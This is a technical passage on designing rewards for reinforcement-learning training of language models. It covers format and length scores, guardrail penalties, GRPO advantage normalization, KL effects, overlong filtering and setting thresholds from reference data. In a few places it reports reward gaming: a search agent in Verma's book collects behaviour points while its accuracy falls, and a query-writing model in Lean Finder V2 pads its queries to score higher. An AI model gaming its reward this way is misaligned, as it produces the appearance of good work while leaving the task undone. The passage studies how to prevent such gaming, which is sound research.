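In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models without telling them which answers were correct, using a reward based only on the solution's format and length. The format score is 1 if the solution follows the usual conventions and 0 otherwise. The length score rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum.

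A response in the right format gets the sum of the two scores, which is between 0 and 2. A response in the wrong format gets the sum capped at 0, which leaves it between −1 and 0. It can therefore tie with a response in the right format at 0, but never score higher.

This guarantees the ranking without giving every failure the same reward. A response in the wrong format that uses more than about 85% of the maximum length gets a negative reward, which the policy can improve by writing less. Below that length, every wrongly formatted response gets 0, and only correcting the format can raise the reward.

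A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 36.6% to 56.8% with this reward and to 51.6% with the format check alone, so the continuous length term added about five points. Training on correct answers gave 53.0%.

### Penalties that adjust to the group

Even when no failure can outscore a pass, a failing output can have a positive advantage, because advantage is measured against the group's mean reward. Suppose the reward is the average of a writing score between 0 and 1 and a rule check worth 0 or 1. A failure can get at most 0.5, and a pass gets at least 0.5. In a group of four outputs, three break the rules and have writing scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, while the fourth follows them and has a writing score of 0.3. The rewards are 0.45, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.325, so the first output has an advantage of +0.125 despite breaking the rules.

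In *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model scores the quality of a piece of creative writing, and another checks whether it meets all of the user's requirements, such as a word limit. The training code subtracts a penalty δ from the score of every text that breaks a requirement, and recalculates δ for each group so that these texts end up below the group's mean.

For a group of n texts of which k fail, the penalty lowers the group's mean by kδ/n. The best failing text has to end up at least a margin γ below the new mean. Solving for the penalty gives

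δ ≥ (n × best failing score + n × γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k).

In the paper's example, three texts have scores of 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks a rule. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The rewards become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so the failing text has an advantage of −1.

But the failing text still has a higher reward than the weak third text, which followed the rules. Before any division by the standard deviation, the failing text's advantage is −1 and the third text's is −2, so training pushes the third text's probability down more strongly. The penalty would have to be more than 5 to rank the failing text last. The formula guarantees only that failing texts become less likely.

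The penalty also grows as failures become more common. If the first text broke a rule too, δ would be 8 and the rewards would be 0, 0 and 3, so only the weak text would have a positive advantage. If all three failed, the formula would divide by zero. Liao and colleagues leave such groups out of training.

Liao and colleagues compared the method with a fixed average of the two scores. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the average scored 7.13 for writing and followed 84.0% of the instructions in IFEval, a test whose requirements a program can check. With the full method, the results were 7.93 and 86.7%. However, the full method also filtered out uninformative groups, and without this filter the results were 7.34 and 87.1%. The adjusted penalty therefore seems to account for the improvement in following instructions, while most of the improvement in writing came with the filter. On a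 smaller Llama model, the full method did slightly worse than the average on ComplexBench, a harder test of following instructions, at 52.4% against 53.9%.

### Penalties that training adjusts over time

A developer may find it easier to say how many failures are acceptable than how many points to deduct for each one. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer set a tolerated failure rate d, and the training code learns the penalty λ. Each check returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. After each batch, the code changes λ in proportion to the difference between the observed failure rate and d.

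If d is 5% and 20% of a batch fails, λ rises. If only 2% fails, λ falls, and the policy can go back to optimizing mainly for the main reward. Girgis and colleagues also scale the main reward's weight and the λ values of all the checks so that they add up to 1. A check that the policy keeps failing can therefore come to make up most of the training signal.

A learned penalty isn't tied to the range of the continuous score, so a text that fails the check but scores very well otherwise can earn a higher reward than a weak text that passes, provided that the overall failure rate stays near d. This makes a learned penalty better suited to a preference about the average, such as keeping most answers reasonably short, than to a rule that every text has to meet.

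*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to length, with a cost that is 0 up to a token budget and then grows with the excess. In the first version the cost became negative below the budget, which rewarded the policy for every token it saved, and the responses became extremely short. Setting the minimum cost to 0 removed this bonus, so all responses within the budget have the same cost, as they would with a guardrail.

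They also cap the penalty weight λ so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. A large fixed penalty guarantees the opposite ordering. For a budget B and a maximum length L, the cap is B / (L − B), which is 0.6 for a budget of 1,500 tokens and a maximum of 4,000. The longest possible answer exceeds that budget by 2,500 tokens, or 1.67 times the budget, so it loses at most 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 point. If it is correct, it earns 1 point before the penalty and still scores at least 0, the score of a short wrong answer.

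### How strongly zeroing acts under a KL penalty

The rankings so far determine which outputs training favours, but not how rare the failures eventually become. With a KL penalty, that depends on the size of the gap in reward. For a given input, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of output y, π(y) the trained policy's probability and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

average of r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

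where the average is over outputs drawn from π. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β × log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first part does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

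Zeroing gives a failing output a reward of 0, while a passing output keeps its score s. Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so at the optimum the odds of the failing output against the passing one are the starting odds divided by exp(s/β).

With β = 0.1, this factor is exp(5), or about 148, when s = 0.5, but only exp(0.5), or about 1.65, when s = 0.05. Suppose half of the starting model's outputs fail the check. The best policy then fails 0.7% of the time if every passing output scores 0.5, but 38% of the time if every passing output scores 0.05, because the reward for passing is too small to justify moving far from the starting model.

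Such low scores are common when the reward is a product. For example, three terms of 0.37 multiply to 0.05. Zeroing is therefore weakest on difficult inputs, where even passing outputs score low. A fixed penalty δ instead divides the odds of every failing output by an extra factor of exp(δ/β), whatever the passing outputs score.

The factor exp(s/β) measures the total change from the starting model, part of which would happen without a guardrail. In the Mars rover example, the full rewrite scored 0.336, and the fragment containing only its first sentence would have scored 0.288 without the brevity check. At β = 0.1, training divides the odds of the fragment by about 29 with the check, but would divide them by only 1.6 without it. The guardrail therefore accounts for a factor of 18, or exp(0.288/0.1), and has the strongest effect on failures that would otherwise have scored best.

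A smaller β makes even a slight gap matter. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, at which a score of 0.05 gives a factor of 3.5. Xin and colleagues used 0.001, at which the same score gives exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. The formula is only a guide to what the reward favours in the long run, because a real training run stops long before it reaches such an optimum and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the gaps.

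*LACONIC* replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round, so the KL penalty limits only how far the policy moves within a round. If every round reached its optimum with the same rewards, the factors by which each round reduces the odds of a failing output would multiply. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would then reduce those odds by a factor of 148, even relative to a passing output that scored only 0.05.

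## What does a guardrail do to the learning signal?

The policy learns from differences between outputs for the same input, so a guardrail can steer it towards passing outputs only if at least one of those outputs passes and at least one fails.

### How often a group contains both

Suppose each output passes with probability p, independently of the others. All k outputs in a group pass with probability p^k and all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of a mixed group is

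1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

| Pass rate | 4 outputs | 8 outputs | 16 outputs | 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula gives the same result for pass rates of 2% and 98%, but the low rate is a much bigger problem. At 98%, the policy hardly needs the guardrail, and an occasional group with both passes and failures is probably enough to keep failures rare. At 2%, nearly every output fails, and 85% of groups of eight contain no passing output to learn from.

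An average pass rate can also hide the problem. If every output passes for half of the inputs and every output fails for the other half, the average is 50%, but no group contains both passes and failures.

When every output in a group passes the guardrail, the continuous terms alone determine the advantages. When every output fails a zeroing guardrail, all the rewards and their mean are 0, so every advantage is 0 too. The policy then learns nothing from the group, even if some outputs were much better than others. A fixed penalty avoids this problem because it preserves the differences between failing outputs.

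In mathematics training the reward is often just 1 or 0, so a group of answers to the same problem provides no learning signal if all of them succeed or all fail. In *DLER*, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and an answer earned 1 if it was correct and no longer than 4,000 tokens. At the start of training, all 16 answers earned 0 on nearly half of the problems, mostly because every answer was too long. The success rate probably varied a lot between problems, but a rate of 4% on every problem would produce the same result. Later, all 16 answers earned 1 on close to 40% of the problems.

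*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a remedy called dynamic sampling. The training code discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full. *PyVision-RL* (2026) describes a similar filter for models that work with images by writing code.

Dynamic sampling keeps the update from being diluted, but it doesn't make successes more common. At a pass rate of 2%, the code would have to generate about 54 outputs, or nearly seven groups of eight, to find one group with both passes and failures. A developer who also uses continuous terms should discard only groups in which all the rewards are equal, since the policy can still learn to write better from a group in which every output passes.

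In *DLER*, dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups, changed the length of the answers. Without it, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. *DLER* attributes this to easy problems with short answers coming to dominate the batch. With dynamic sampling, answers first became shorter and then grew again towards the limit.

### One failure among eight

Suppose seven outputs pass with a score of 0.4 and the guardrail sets the eighth output's score to 0. The mean is 0.35, so each passing output has an advantage of +0.05 and the failing one has −0.35. Training pushes the failing output down seven times as hard as it pushes any passing output up. If only one of the eight passes, the mean is 0.05, and the advantages are +0.35 for the pass and −0.05 for each failure.

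GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.132 with one failure, so the advantages become +0.38 and −2.65. Because the division removes the scale, they would be the same if the seven passing outputs had scored 0.04 instead of 0.4. The previous section showed that zeroing has little effect under a KL penalty when passing outputs score low. Dividing by the standard deviation largely corrects this in the advantages, since even a tiny gap between passes and failures produces a full-sized update.

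But the same division also affects how the policy learns from the continuous terms. In the next example, all eight outputs pass at first, four scoring 0.42 and four scoring 0.38. Then one of the outputs scoring 0.38 breaks the length limit, and its reward drops to 0.

| Output | Advantage when all pass | Normalized | Advantage with one failure | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better pass, 0.42 | +0.02 | +1.00 | +0.07 | +0.50 |
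| Weaker pass, 0.38 | −0.02 | −1.00 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| Failure, 0 | – | – | −0.35 | −2.62 |

The failure lowers the mean, so the weaker passing outputs now have a positive advantage and training makes them more likely. It also raises the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.13, so a score difference of 0.02 becomes about 0.15 after normalization instead of 1. Training still favors an output that scores 0.42 over one that scores 0.38, but much less strongly.

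The training method in *Keep it Simple* subtracts the mean without dividing, so it has only the first effect. The gap between the better and weaker passes stays at 0.04 whether or not another output fails.

A weaker signal can help. If the difference between 0.42 and 0.38 is mostly noise in the fluency score, GRPO exaggerates that noise when all the outputs pass, and a failure dampens it. But the weight of the continuous terms then depends on whether the sample includes a failure.

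This also complicates a common way to select training data, which is to keep the groups whose rewards vary most. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, *RAGEN-2* (2026) found that this method improved performance, whereas filters based on length or on the randomness of the output were less reliable. With a zeroing guardrail, however, the groups that vary most are usually those with both passing and failing outputs, so the method would favor groups in which a failure outweighs the differences between good outputs.

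### Normalizing over the whole batch

*DLER* subtracts the group mean, as GRPO does, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so all groups share one scale. In the example above, suppose 15% of the groups in a batch contain one failure and the rest contain none. The standard deviation over the batch is then about 0.055, so a difference of 0.02 between two passing outputs becomes 0.36 in every group.

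However, the failing output's normalized advantage grows in magnitude from −2.62 to about −6.4, because most groups in the batch vary very little. Batch normalization protects the continuous terms from chance failures, but it can give each rare failure more weight.

When rewards are 1 or 0, GRPO can give rare successes extra weight because it divides by each group's standard deviation. A single success among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.9, while each success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. If both groups were divided by the same number, the single success would count only about 1.9 times as much as each success in the evenly split group.

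The *DLER* experiments trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition-level math problems, with truncation at 4,000 tokens as the only length penalty. Under GRPO, accuracy on the AIME competition kept falling as the answers got shorter. With batch normalization, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at roughly the same length.

The paper's explanation is that tight limits make the rewards more variable, which biases GRPO's advantages. Before training, the average variance of the advantages was 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 16,000. But these figures may simply be the share of mixed groups, because GRPO's normalized advantages have a variance of 1 in every mixed group and 0 in every uniform one. If so, the tighter limit produced more groups the model could learn from. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence for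 batch normalization than this explanation is.

*DLER* also raises the limit on how much a token's probability can increase. GRPO makes several updates from the same set of outputs, and once a token is 1.2 times as probable as it was at the start of the round, a positive advantage no longer raises its probability. As Yu and colleagues point out, a token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore reach only about 0.012. In *DLER*, only about 1% of tokens hit this limit, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Raising the limit to 1.28 kept the model's outputs more varied, which should also make mixed groups more common.

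With batch normalization, the higher limit and dynamic sampling, the average answer across five tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Accuracy on AIME was 55.4% before training and 55.6% after, and it rose slightly on the other four tests. With these three changes, training could therefore produce good results even though overlong answers simply scored zero.

### When rewards have only a few possible values

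Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, studied prompts with up to six requirements, such as a required ending or a forbidden word. A program checks each requirement, like a separate guardrail, and the reward is the share of requirements that the output meets.

They describe three faults in GRPO's normalization. First, it inflates small differences. If seven outputs meet five of six requirements and one meets all six, the best output's advantage is +2.65, the same as if the others had met none. Second, when all the outputs in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. Third, subtracting the mean discards the absolute level of the rewards, so a group whose outputs meet nearly every requirement can have the same advantages as one whose outputs meet hardly any.

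Their main remedy adds a fixed standard to the comparison within the group. For a prompt with C requirements and an output with reward r, they compute

δ = 2 × √C × (r − 0.5).

With four requirements, δ is +2 if the output meets all of them, 0 if it meets half and −2 if it meets none. The final advantage is 80% group comparison and 20% δ. If every output in a group fails all four requirements, training now makes all of those outputs less likely, but the policy gets no information about what to write instead. Raising the share of δ to 40% moved the policy further from its starting point without raising the reward much.

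They also limit the size of advantages. Each advantage v is replaced by 1.25 × tanh(0.8v) if it is positive and 2 × tanh(0.8v) if it is negative, and both functions flatten out at large values. In the group with seven equal passes and one failure, the failure's advantage shrinks from −2.65 to −1.94, while a pass's advantage hardly changes. The advantage of a single success among seven failures would shrink much more, from +2.65 to +1.21.

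A third change makes mixed groups more likely. The code samples outputs at a range of temperatures, for example 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, instead of using the same amount of randomness for all of them. Low temperatures produce the policy's most typical outputs, and high ones produce more unusual outputs.

For Gemma-2-2B, the better remedy depended on group size. After GRPO with groups of eight, the model met every requirement of a prompt 29.0% of the time on the paper's own test. Adding the fixed standard raised this to 32.6%, while varied temperatures raised it only to 29.6%. With groups of four, the model scored 28.6% with GRPO alone, 28.5% with the fixed standard and 30.6% with varied temperatures. Varied sampling plausibly helps more in small groups because they are more likely to be uniform. On Llama-3.2-3B, most improvements on this test were about one point or less, so the remedies are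 useful but modest.

### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them up, then normalizes the sum over the batch. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference from GRPO with groups of two outputs scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the outputs advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups (the standard deviation divides by n − 1). GDPO gives the second group −1.41 and +1.41 before the batch step, because the better output scores higher on both rewards.

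The same method can stop a failed check from hiding differences in quality, provided the guardrail is a separate reward and doesn't multiply the score. In the earlier group, four outputs have a continuous score of 0.42 and four have 0.38, and one of the weaker outputs fails the check. The normalized advantages, before the batch step, are:

| Output | From the continuous score | From the guardrail | Sum |
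|---|---|---|---|
| Better pass | +1.00 | +0.38 | +1.38 |
| Weaker pass | −1.00 | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| Failure | −1.00 | −2.65 | −3.65 |

The gap between better and weaker passing outputs stays at 2, and training again makes the weaker ones less likely. If all eight outputs failed, the policy would still learn something from the continuous score.

The drawback is that a failing output can now rank above a passing one. If half of the group fails, the guardrail adds only +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, so a failing output whose continuous score is two standard deviations above the mean would still total +1. Zeroing avoids this, as the previous section explained.

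GDPO also can't help when two rewards are exact opposites. Suppose three outputs have first rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and second rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The two sets of normalized advantages are negatives of each other, so with equal weights they cancel and every output still gets 0, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO can distinguish these outputs.

In practice, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with one reward of 0 or 1 for format and another between −3 and 3 for correctness. Averaged over five runs, the format was right 76.3% of the time after GRPO and 80.7% after GDPO. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 0.6 percentage points. In the mathematics experiments that simply added the correctness and length rewards, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy was 23.1% after GRPO and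 29.4% after GDPO, and the share of answers over the length limit was 10.8% after GRPO and 6.5% after GDPO.

Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would avoid the shrinkage in the earlier example. On the tool-calling task, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way formatted 0% of its answers correctly. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, so it probably dominated the updates. Without the division, the relative sizes of the rewards matter more, and a small pass-or-fail term can have little effect on training.

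GDPO may not suit every task. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) has a chapter on it titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

### Zeroing a long text or leaving it out

Some developers mask an overlong output after it is generated, so its words contribute nothing to the update. This is called overlong filtering, and it has a different effect from a reward of 0. In the group with seven scores of 0.4 and one failure, a reward of 0 gives the failing output an advantage of −0.35, which makes the model less likely to produce it. Filtering removes that penalty. If the code also leaves the output out of the mean, the other seven all have an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

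Yu and colleagues introduced filtering because they thought the usual penalty for cut-off answers could discourage sound reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. An answer cut off at the maximum length was penalized even if its reasoning was sound up to that point.

They later added the soft overlong penalty, the graded penalty that *ReToolSQL* also uses. Here it starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches 1 at 20,480, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens still earns 0.5, well above a wrong answer of any length. They added the parts of their method one at a time:

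| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + overlong filtering | 36% |
| + higher limit on probability increases | 38% |
| + soft overlong penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Filtering added six points and the soft penalty three. Each row of the table also includes the changes from the rows above it, so we can't tell how much either would add alone or in a different order. The largest improvement came with dynamic sampling, which changes neither the reward nor the treatment of long answers.

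*rStar2-Agent* (2025) had less success with filtering, and found that it brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong outputs. Many of these outputs were repetitive, and without a negative reward, training did not discourage them. The team went back to giving truncated outputs a negative reward.

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested DAPO's filtering and soft penalty on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a 3-billion-parameter model, and found that neither helped. Filtering led to the longest outputs. The soft penalty led to the shortest, and their shortness seemed to limit how much the model explored. The penalty may have started too early. It covered an interval of 2,048 tokens, and the maximum length in these experiments was generally 3,072, so it probably began at around 1,000 tokens.

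*EasyPPO* (2026) gives the clearest account of what can go wrong. It uses PPO, an older method in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward and supplies the baseline. When neither network was trained on truncated outputs, the average reward of the finished outputs rose, but the share of truncated outputs approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low.

This happens because filtering optimizes the average reward of finished outputs only. Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its texts with an average reward of 0.6, and another finishes 10% with an average of 0.7. If unfinished texts count as 0, the first policy averages 0.54 over all outputs and the second 0.07, but filtering favors the second because its finished texts score higher. *EasyPPO* therefore keeps truncated outputs in the critic's training and filters them only from the policy's updates. This helped, but truncation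 still spiked and the reward dropped.

These results probably differ largely because the long outputs contained different things. *DAPO* allowed over 20,000 tokens, and some of its truncated answers may well have been good reasoning that needed more room. The long outputs in *rStar2-Agent* were often loops. A guardrail is meant to discourage outputs that the developer already knows are bad, so zeroing is the better choice there. Filtering makes more sense when the length limit is set by the available computing power and exceeding it is not a strong sign of poor quality.

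### Does the reward have to be differentiable?

Verma raises a more basic objection to pass-or-fail checks. The book describes a search agent, a model that looks up information to answer questions. Its reward was an F1 score for how well the answer's words matched a reference, plus points for good behaviour such as using the retrieved passages. The agent learned to collect the behaviour points without answering correctly. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

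Verma's solution was to multiply the behaviour points by a gate, F1 × sigmoid(F1), where sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function. The gate is 0 at an F1 of 0, 0.17 at 0.3, 0.47 at 0.7 and 0.73 at 1. Verma argues against a hard gate of 0 or 1 because it jumps at the threshold, which makes updates unstable and gives an almost-right answer no signal. Verma writes that a smooth gate "keeps the reward differentiable".

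Differentiability, however, is not the problem. Let π(y) be the probability of output y and r(y) its reward. The expected reward is

J = sum over all y of π(y) × r(y).

Changing the model's parameters changes π(y), but the reward of a given text stays the same. The derivative of J is therefore the sum of r(y) times the derivative of π(y). Since the derivative of π(y) equals π(y) times the derivative of log π(y), this becomes

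derivative of J = average of r(y) × derivative of log π(y),

where the average is over outputs drawn from the policy. The reward appears only as a number that multiplies the derivative, so it can jump as sharply as the developer likes. Rennie and colleagues used reinforcement learning for exactly this reason, and Laban and colleagues describe their own task as maximizing a non-differentiable reward. Verma's smooth gate doesn't make the reward differentiable in the model's parameters either. F1 counts matching words in a finished text, and a small change in the parameters can't change half a word.

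Each rewrite either passes or fails the check, but the expected reward changes smoothly as the policy changes. The Mars rover passage, for example, has a 22-word minimum. If the policy's lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five words, about 2% of rewrites reach the minimum when the average length is 12 words, 50% when it is 22, and 98% when it is 32. Every small increase in average length raises the pass rate a little.

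The difficulty is finding outputs on both sides of the threshold. When rewrites average 12 words, only about 17% of groups of eight contain a pass, and every rewrite in the other groups gets 0. A graded score could still rank a 21-word rewrite above a 5-word one, which is the sound part of Verma's argument. It would also make individual updates less noisy, because two nearly identical texts on either side of a limit would no longer get very different rewards.

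Even this advantage is smaller in Verma's own reward than the argument implies. F1 counts separately from the gated behaviour points, so even under a hard gate, an almost-right answer would lose only the behaviour points and still earn more than a completely wrong one. None of the four completed ablations of the reward and training method includes a hard gate, so there is no direct evidence that one would have done worse.

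Verma also warns that the smooth gate fails if F1 is close to 0 for almost every output, because the gate then stays closed. The book recommends first training on example answers, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. All three make it more likely that the policy's outputs will earn different rewards. A smooth formula can't create those differences if every output scores 0.

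## How are thresholds chosen from reference data?

Laban and colleagues took the lower and upper limits of their length band, 0.6 and 1.5, from rewrites by professional editors. These rewrites served as reference data, which are examples of good outputs that show a developer what is normal.

### From paired texts to a length band

The editors worked for Newsela, whose public release contains 1,911 groups of articles. Laban and colleagues used a coarse alignment program to match harder paragraphs with easier ones, aiming for a gap of four grade levels. This produced 40,000 pairs.

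The developer next computes the compression ratio of each pair and picks two limits that nearly all the ratios fall between. The limits of 0.6 and 1.5 pass 98% of the pairs, but other applications may need different limits, according to the paper.

The remaining 2%, about 800 human rewrites, would have scored zero. Some may be alignment errors, since a program that matches a paragraph with only half of its simplified version will produce a very low ratio. Others are probably good rewrites, because a paragraph full of job titles can lose half its words without losing much meaning, and one full of technical terms may need twice as many words. Most good rewrites of paragraphs like these could fall outside the band, so the band probably rejects good rewrites mainly for certain kinds of source text.

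Many pairs of limits would pass 98%, so that figure alone doesn't determine the band. The paper doesn't say how the remaining 2% divides between too short and too long. The average ratio in a test set of 500 pairs was 0.918. A rewrite with that ratio would reach the lower limit if its length were divided by 1.53, and the upper limit if its length were multiplied by 1.63. These similar factors are consistent with a roughly even split, but both limits are round numbers and the real split could be uneven.

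### Typical values for scores, extreme values for guardrails

The same pairs also helped to set the continuous terms, but in a different way. The vocabulary target, a rise of 0.4 in word frequency, is the median of the pairs. For sentence structure, Laban and colleagues plotted the drop in reading grade against the original grade and fitted a line in three pieces. If G is the grade of the source, the target drop is

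- 0.1 if G is below 4,
- 0.5 × G − 1.9 if G is between 4 and 12,
- 0.8 × G − 5.6 if G is 12 or more.

A paragraph at grade 14 should therefore become 5.6 grades easier.

For fluency, the references set the scale of the score. The part that uses a language model is

fluency = 1 − (LM(source) − LM(output)) / λ,

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where LM is the average log-probability of the words. The constant λ determines how quickly the score falls as the output becomes less probable than the source. Laban and colleagues chose 1.3 because the editors' rewrites then score 0.9 on average. Doubling λ would raise that average to about 0.95 and leave less room between good writing and bad.

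The two simplicity terms reward closeness to the centre of the human distribution, while the guardrail sets limits at its tails. A rewrite with a ratio of 1.3 is unusual, but it gets the same result from the guardrail as one at 0.92. By contrast, a rewrite whose vocabulary shift is far from the median loses part of its score.

Despite that difference, a continuous term can reject more human rewrites than a guardrail does. In the Newsela pairs, 91% of rewrites have a positive vocabulary shift. The other 9%, about 3,600 human rewrites, have a vocabulary score of 0, and because the reward is a product, their total reward would also be 0. That is more than four times the number the brevity guardrail rejects, and it doesn't include rewrites that score 0 because their shift is 0.8 or more. A developer who checks references only against the guardrails would miss this, so it makes sense to score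 the references with the whole reward.

A system can also control length with only a central target. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a length reward of exp(−|T − L| / T), where L is the length of the summary and T is a target computed from a small validation set. In early trials, summaries had been up to five times the target length, which would score 0.02. But a summary 30% over the target, which may be good, scores only 0.74, and an empty summary scores 0.37, the same as one twice the target length. A band would accept the summary that is 30% over and reject the empty one.

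### How many references are enough?

A tail contains few texts, so a developer needs far more references to locate a limit than to find a typical value. Suppose 2% of all good rewrites fall outside a band. A sample of n references estimates this share with a standard error, or typical error, of

√(0.02 × 0.98 / n).

When the true share of references outside a threshold is 2%, an estimate from 200 references has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, half the size of the share. On average, only four of the 200 would fall outside, and a count of four is compatible with a true share of about 0.5% to 5%. With 40,000 references, the standard error is 0.07 points.

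The table also shows the uncertainty in the ratios themselves. These columns are based on the assumption that the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, with 1% of rewrites beyond each Newsela limit.

| References | Expected number outside the band | Standard error of the 2% share | Standard error of the median ratio | Standard error of the lower limit, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1.0 point | 0.017 | 0.03 |
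| 2,000 | 40 | 0.3 points | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 40,000 | 800 | 0.07 points | 0.001 | 0.002 |

An error of 0.03 in the lower limit is tolerable because it moves the minimum for a 36-word paragraph by only about one word. But real lengths often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, which makes the limits less certain than this.

A small sample also makes a band look slightly better than it is. If a developer drops the two lowest and two highest of 200 ratios and sets the limits at the lowest and highest that remain, the band passes 98% of those references but on average only 97% of new ones.

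The figure for 40,000 pairs is also a little optimistic, because the pairs aren't independent. Each group of articles has about 21 pairs, and paragraphs from the same article probably resemble each other. If all the pairs in a group behaved identically, the sample would be equivalent to only 1,911 independent references, with a standard error of 0.3 points.

More references don't help if they are the wrong kind. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a system that generates five simplifications of a medical text and chooses the best. It doesn't use reinforcement learning, but its selection score includes a length band of 0.55 to 0.85 times the original's length, based on plain-language summaries from Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews. The average Newsela rewrite, at 0.918, would be too long for that band. Ratios also vary within Newsela, where the editors'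 versions of the four passages in Laban and colleagues' reading experiment averaged 1.08.

### Ratios, word counts and short texts

A length ratio works for simplification because a longer source needs a longer rewrite. A headline has about ten words however long the article is, so an absolute limit suits it better. The word limits in *The Summary Loop* match average human lengths. About half of human texts are longer than the average, so such a limit works as a target length but would reject far too many texts as a guardrail.

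Developers also have to count words the same way in the references and the outputs. *The Summary Loop* gives the average length of human summaries from one news collection as 45.75 words in one table and 58.5 in another. The coverage score is the same in both, so the difference may come from how the words were counted. A length band set from one count and applied to the other would be off by more than a quarter.

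Length ratios become erratic when the source is short. The Newsela band allows 6 to 15 words for a ten-word source but only 3 to 7 for a five-word one. A helpful rewrite of the five-word sentence "The judge recused herself yesterday" would be "The judge said yesterday that she would not take part in the case", but this fails because it has 13 words, a ratio of 2.6. *Keep it Simple* largely avoids the problem by simplifying whole paragraphs, where one long explanation changes the ratio less.

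The same thing happens with short answers. *Read Before You Use* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about images, using a graded penalty for answers much longer than the correct one. The penalty starts at twice the correct answer's length and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at four times. If the correct answer is "Paris", the four-word reply "It was in Paris" loses 0.5 and gets the same reward as a concise answer that the judging model considers only half right.

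One remedy is to add a constant to both lengths before dividing. With ten words added, the judge example has a ratio of 23/15, or 1.53, and only just misses the upper limit. But an empty output for the same source has a ratio of 10/15, or 0.67, and passes, so the check also needs a separate minimum length. The five extra words that the Catalan simplification system allows have a similar effect at the upper end. This allowance can't cause an empty output to pass, because that system has no lower limit to weaken.

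That system compares each output with a human simplification of the same sentence. A reference for each input can capture what that text needs, which one band for a whole corpus cannot. However, this requires a human-written simplification for every training example. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* points out that reinforcement learning would otherwise remove the need for such data. Laban and colleagues needed pairs of original and simplified texts only to choose the settings.

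### Limits from percentiles, models and task requirements

In *Lean Finder V2*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a length limit directly from percentiles. They were building a search engine for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics for the proof-checking language Lean. To get training data, they used GRPO to train a second model to write realistic queries that the search engine handled badly. This model could make a query harder just by adding unnecessary text, so they penalized long queries.

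The 40-token limit was based on queries that people and AI coding agents had sent to real Lean search engines. The 90th percentile of query length was 37 tokens for people and 28 for agents, and the 95th was 45 and 34. Above 40 tokens, the penalty grows steadily to 0.15 at 50 tokens and then stays constant. The maximum reward is 1.

Between 5% and 10% of human queries are therefore over the limit, compared with 2% of rewrites in *Keep it Simple*. The stricter limit is acceptable because a developer can penalize more good texts when each one loses less. A 45-token query loses 0.075, whereas a Newsela rewrite outside the band loses its entire reward.

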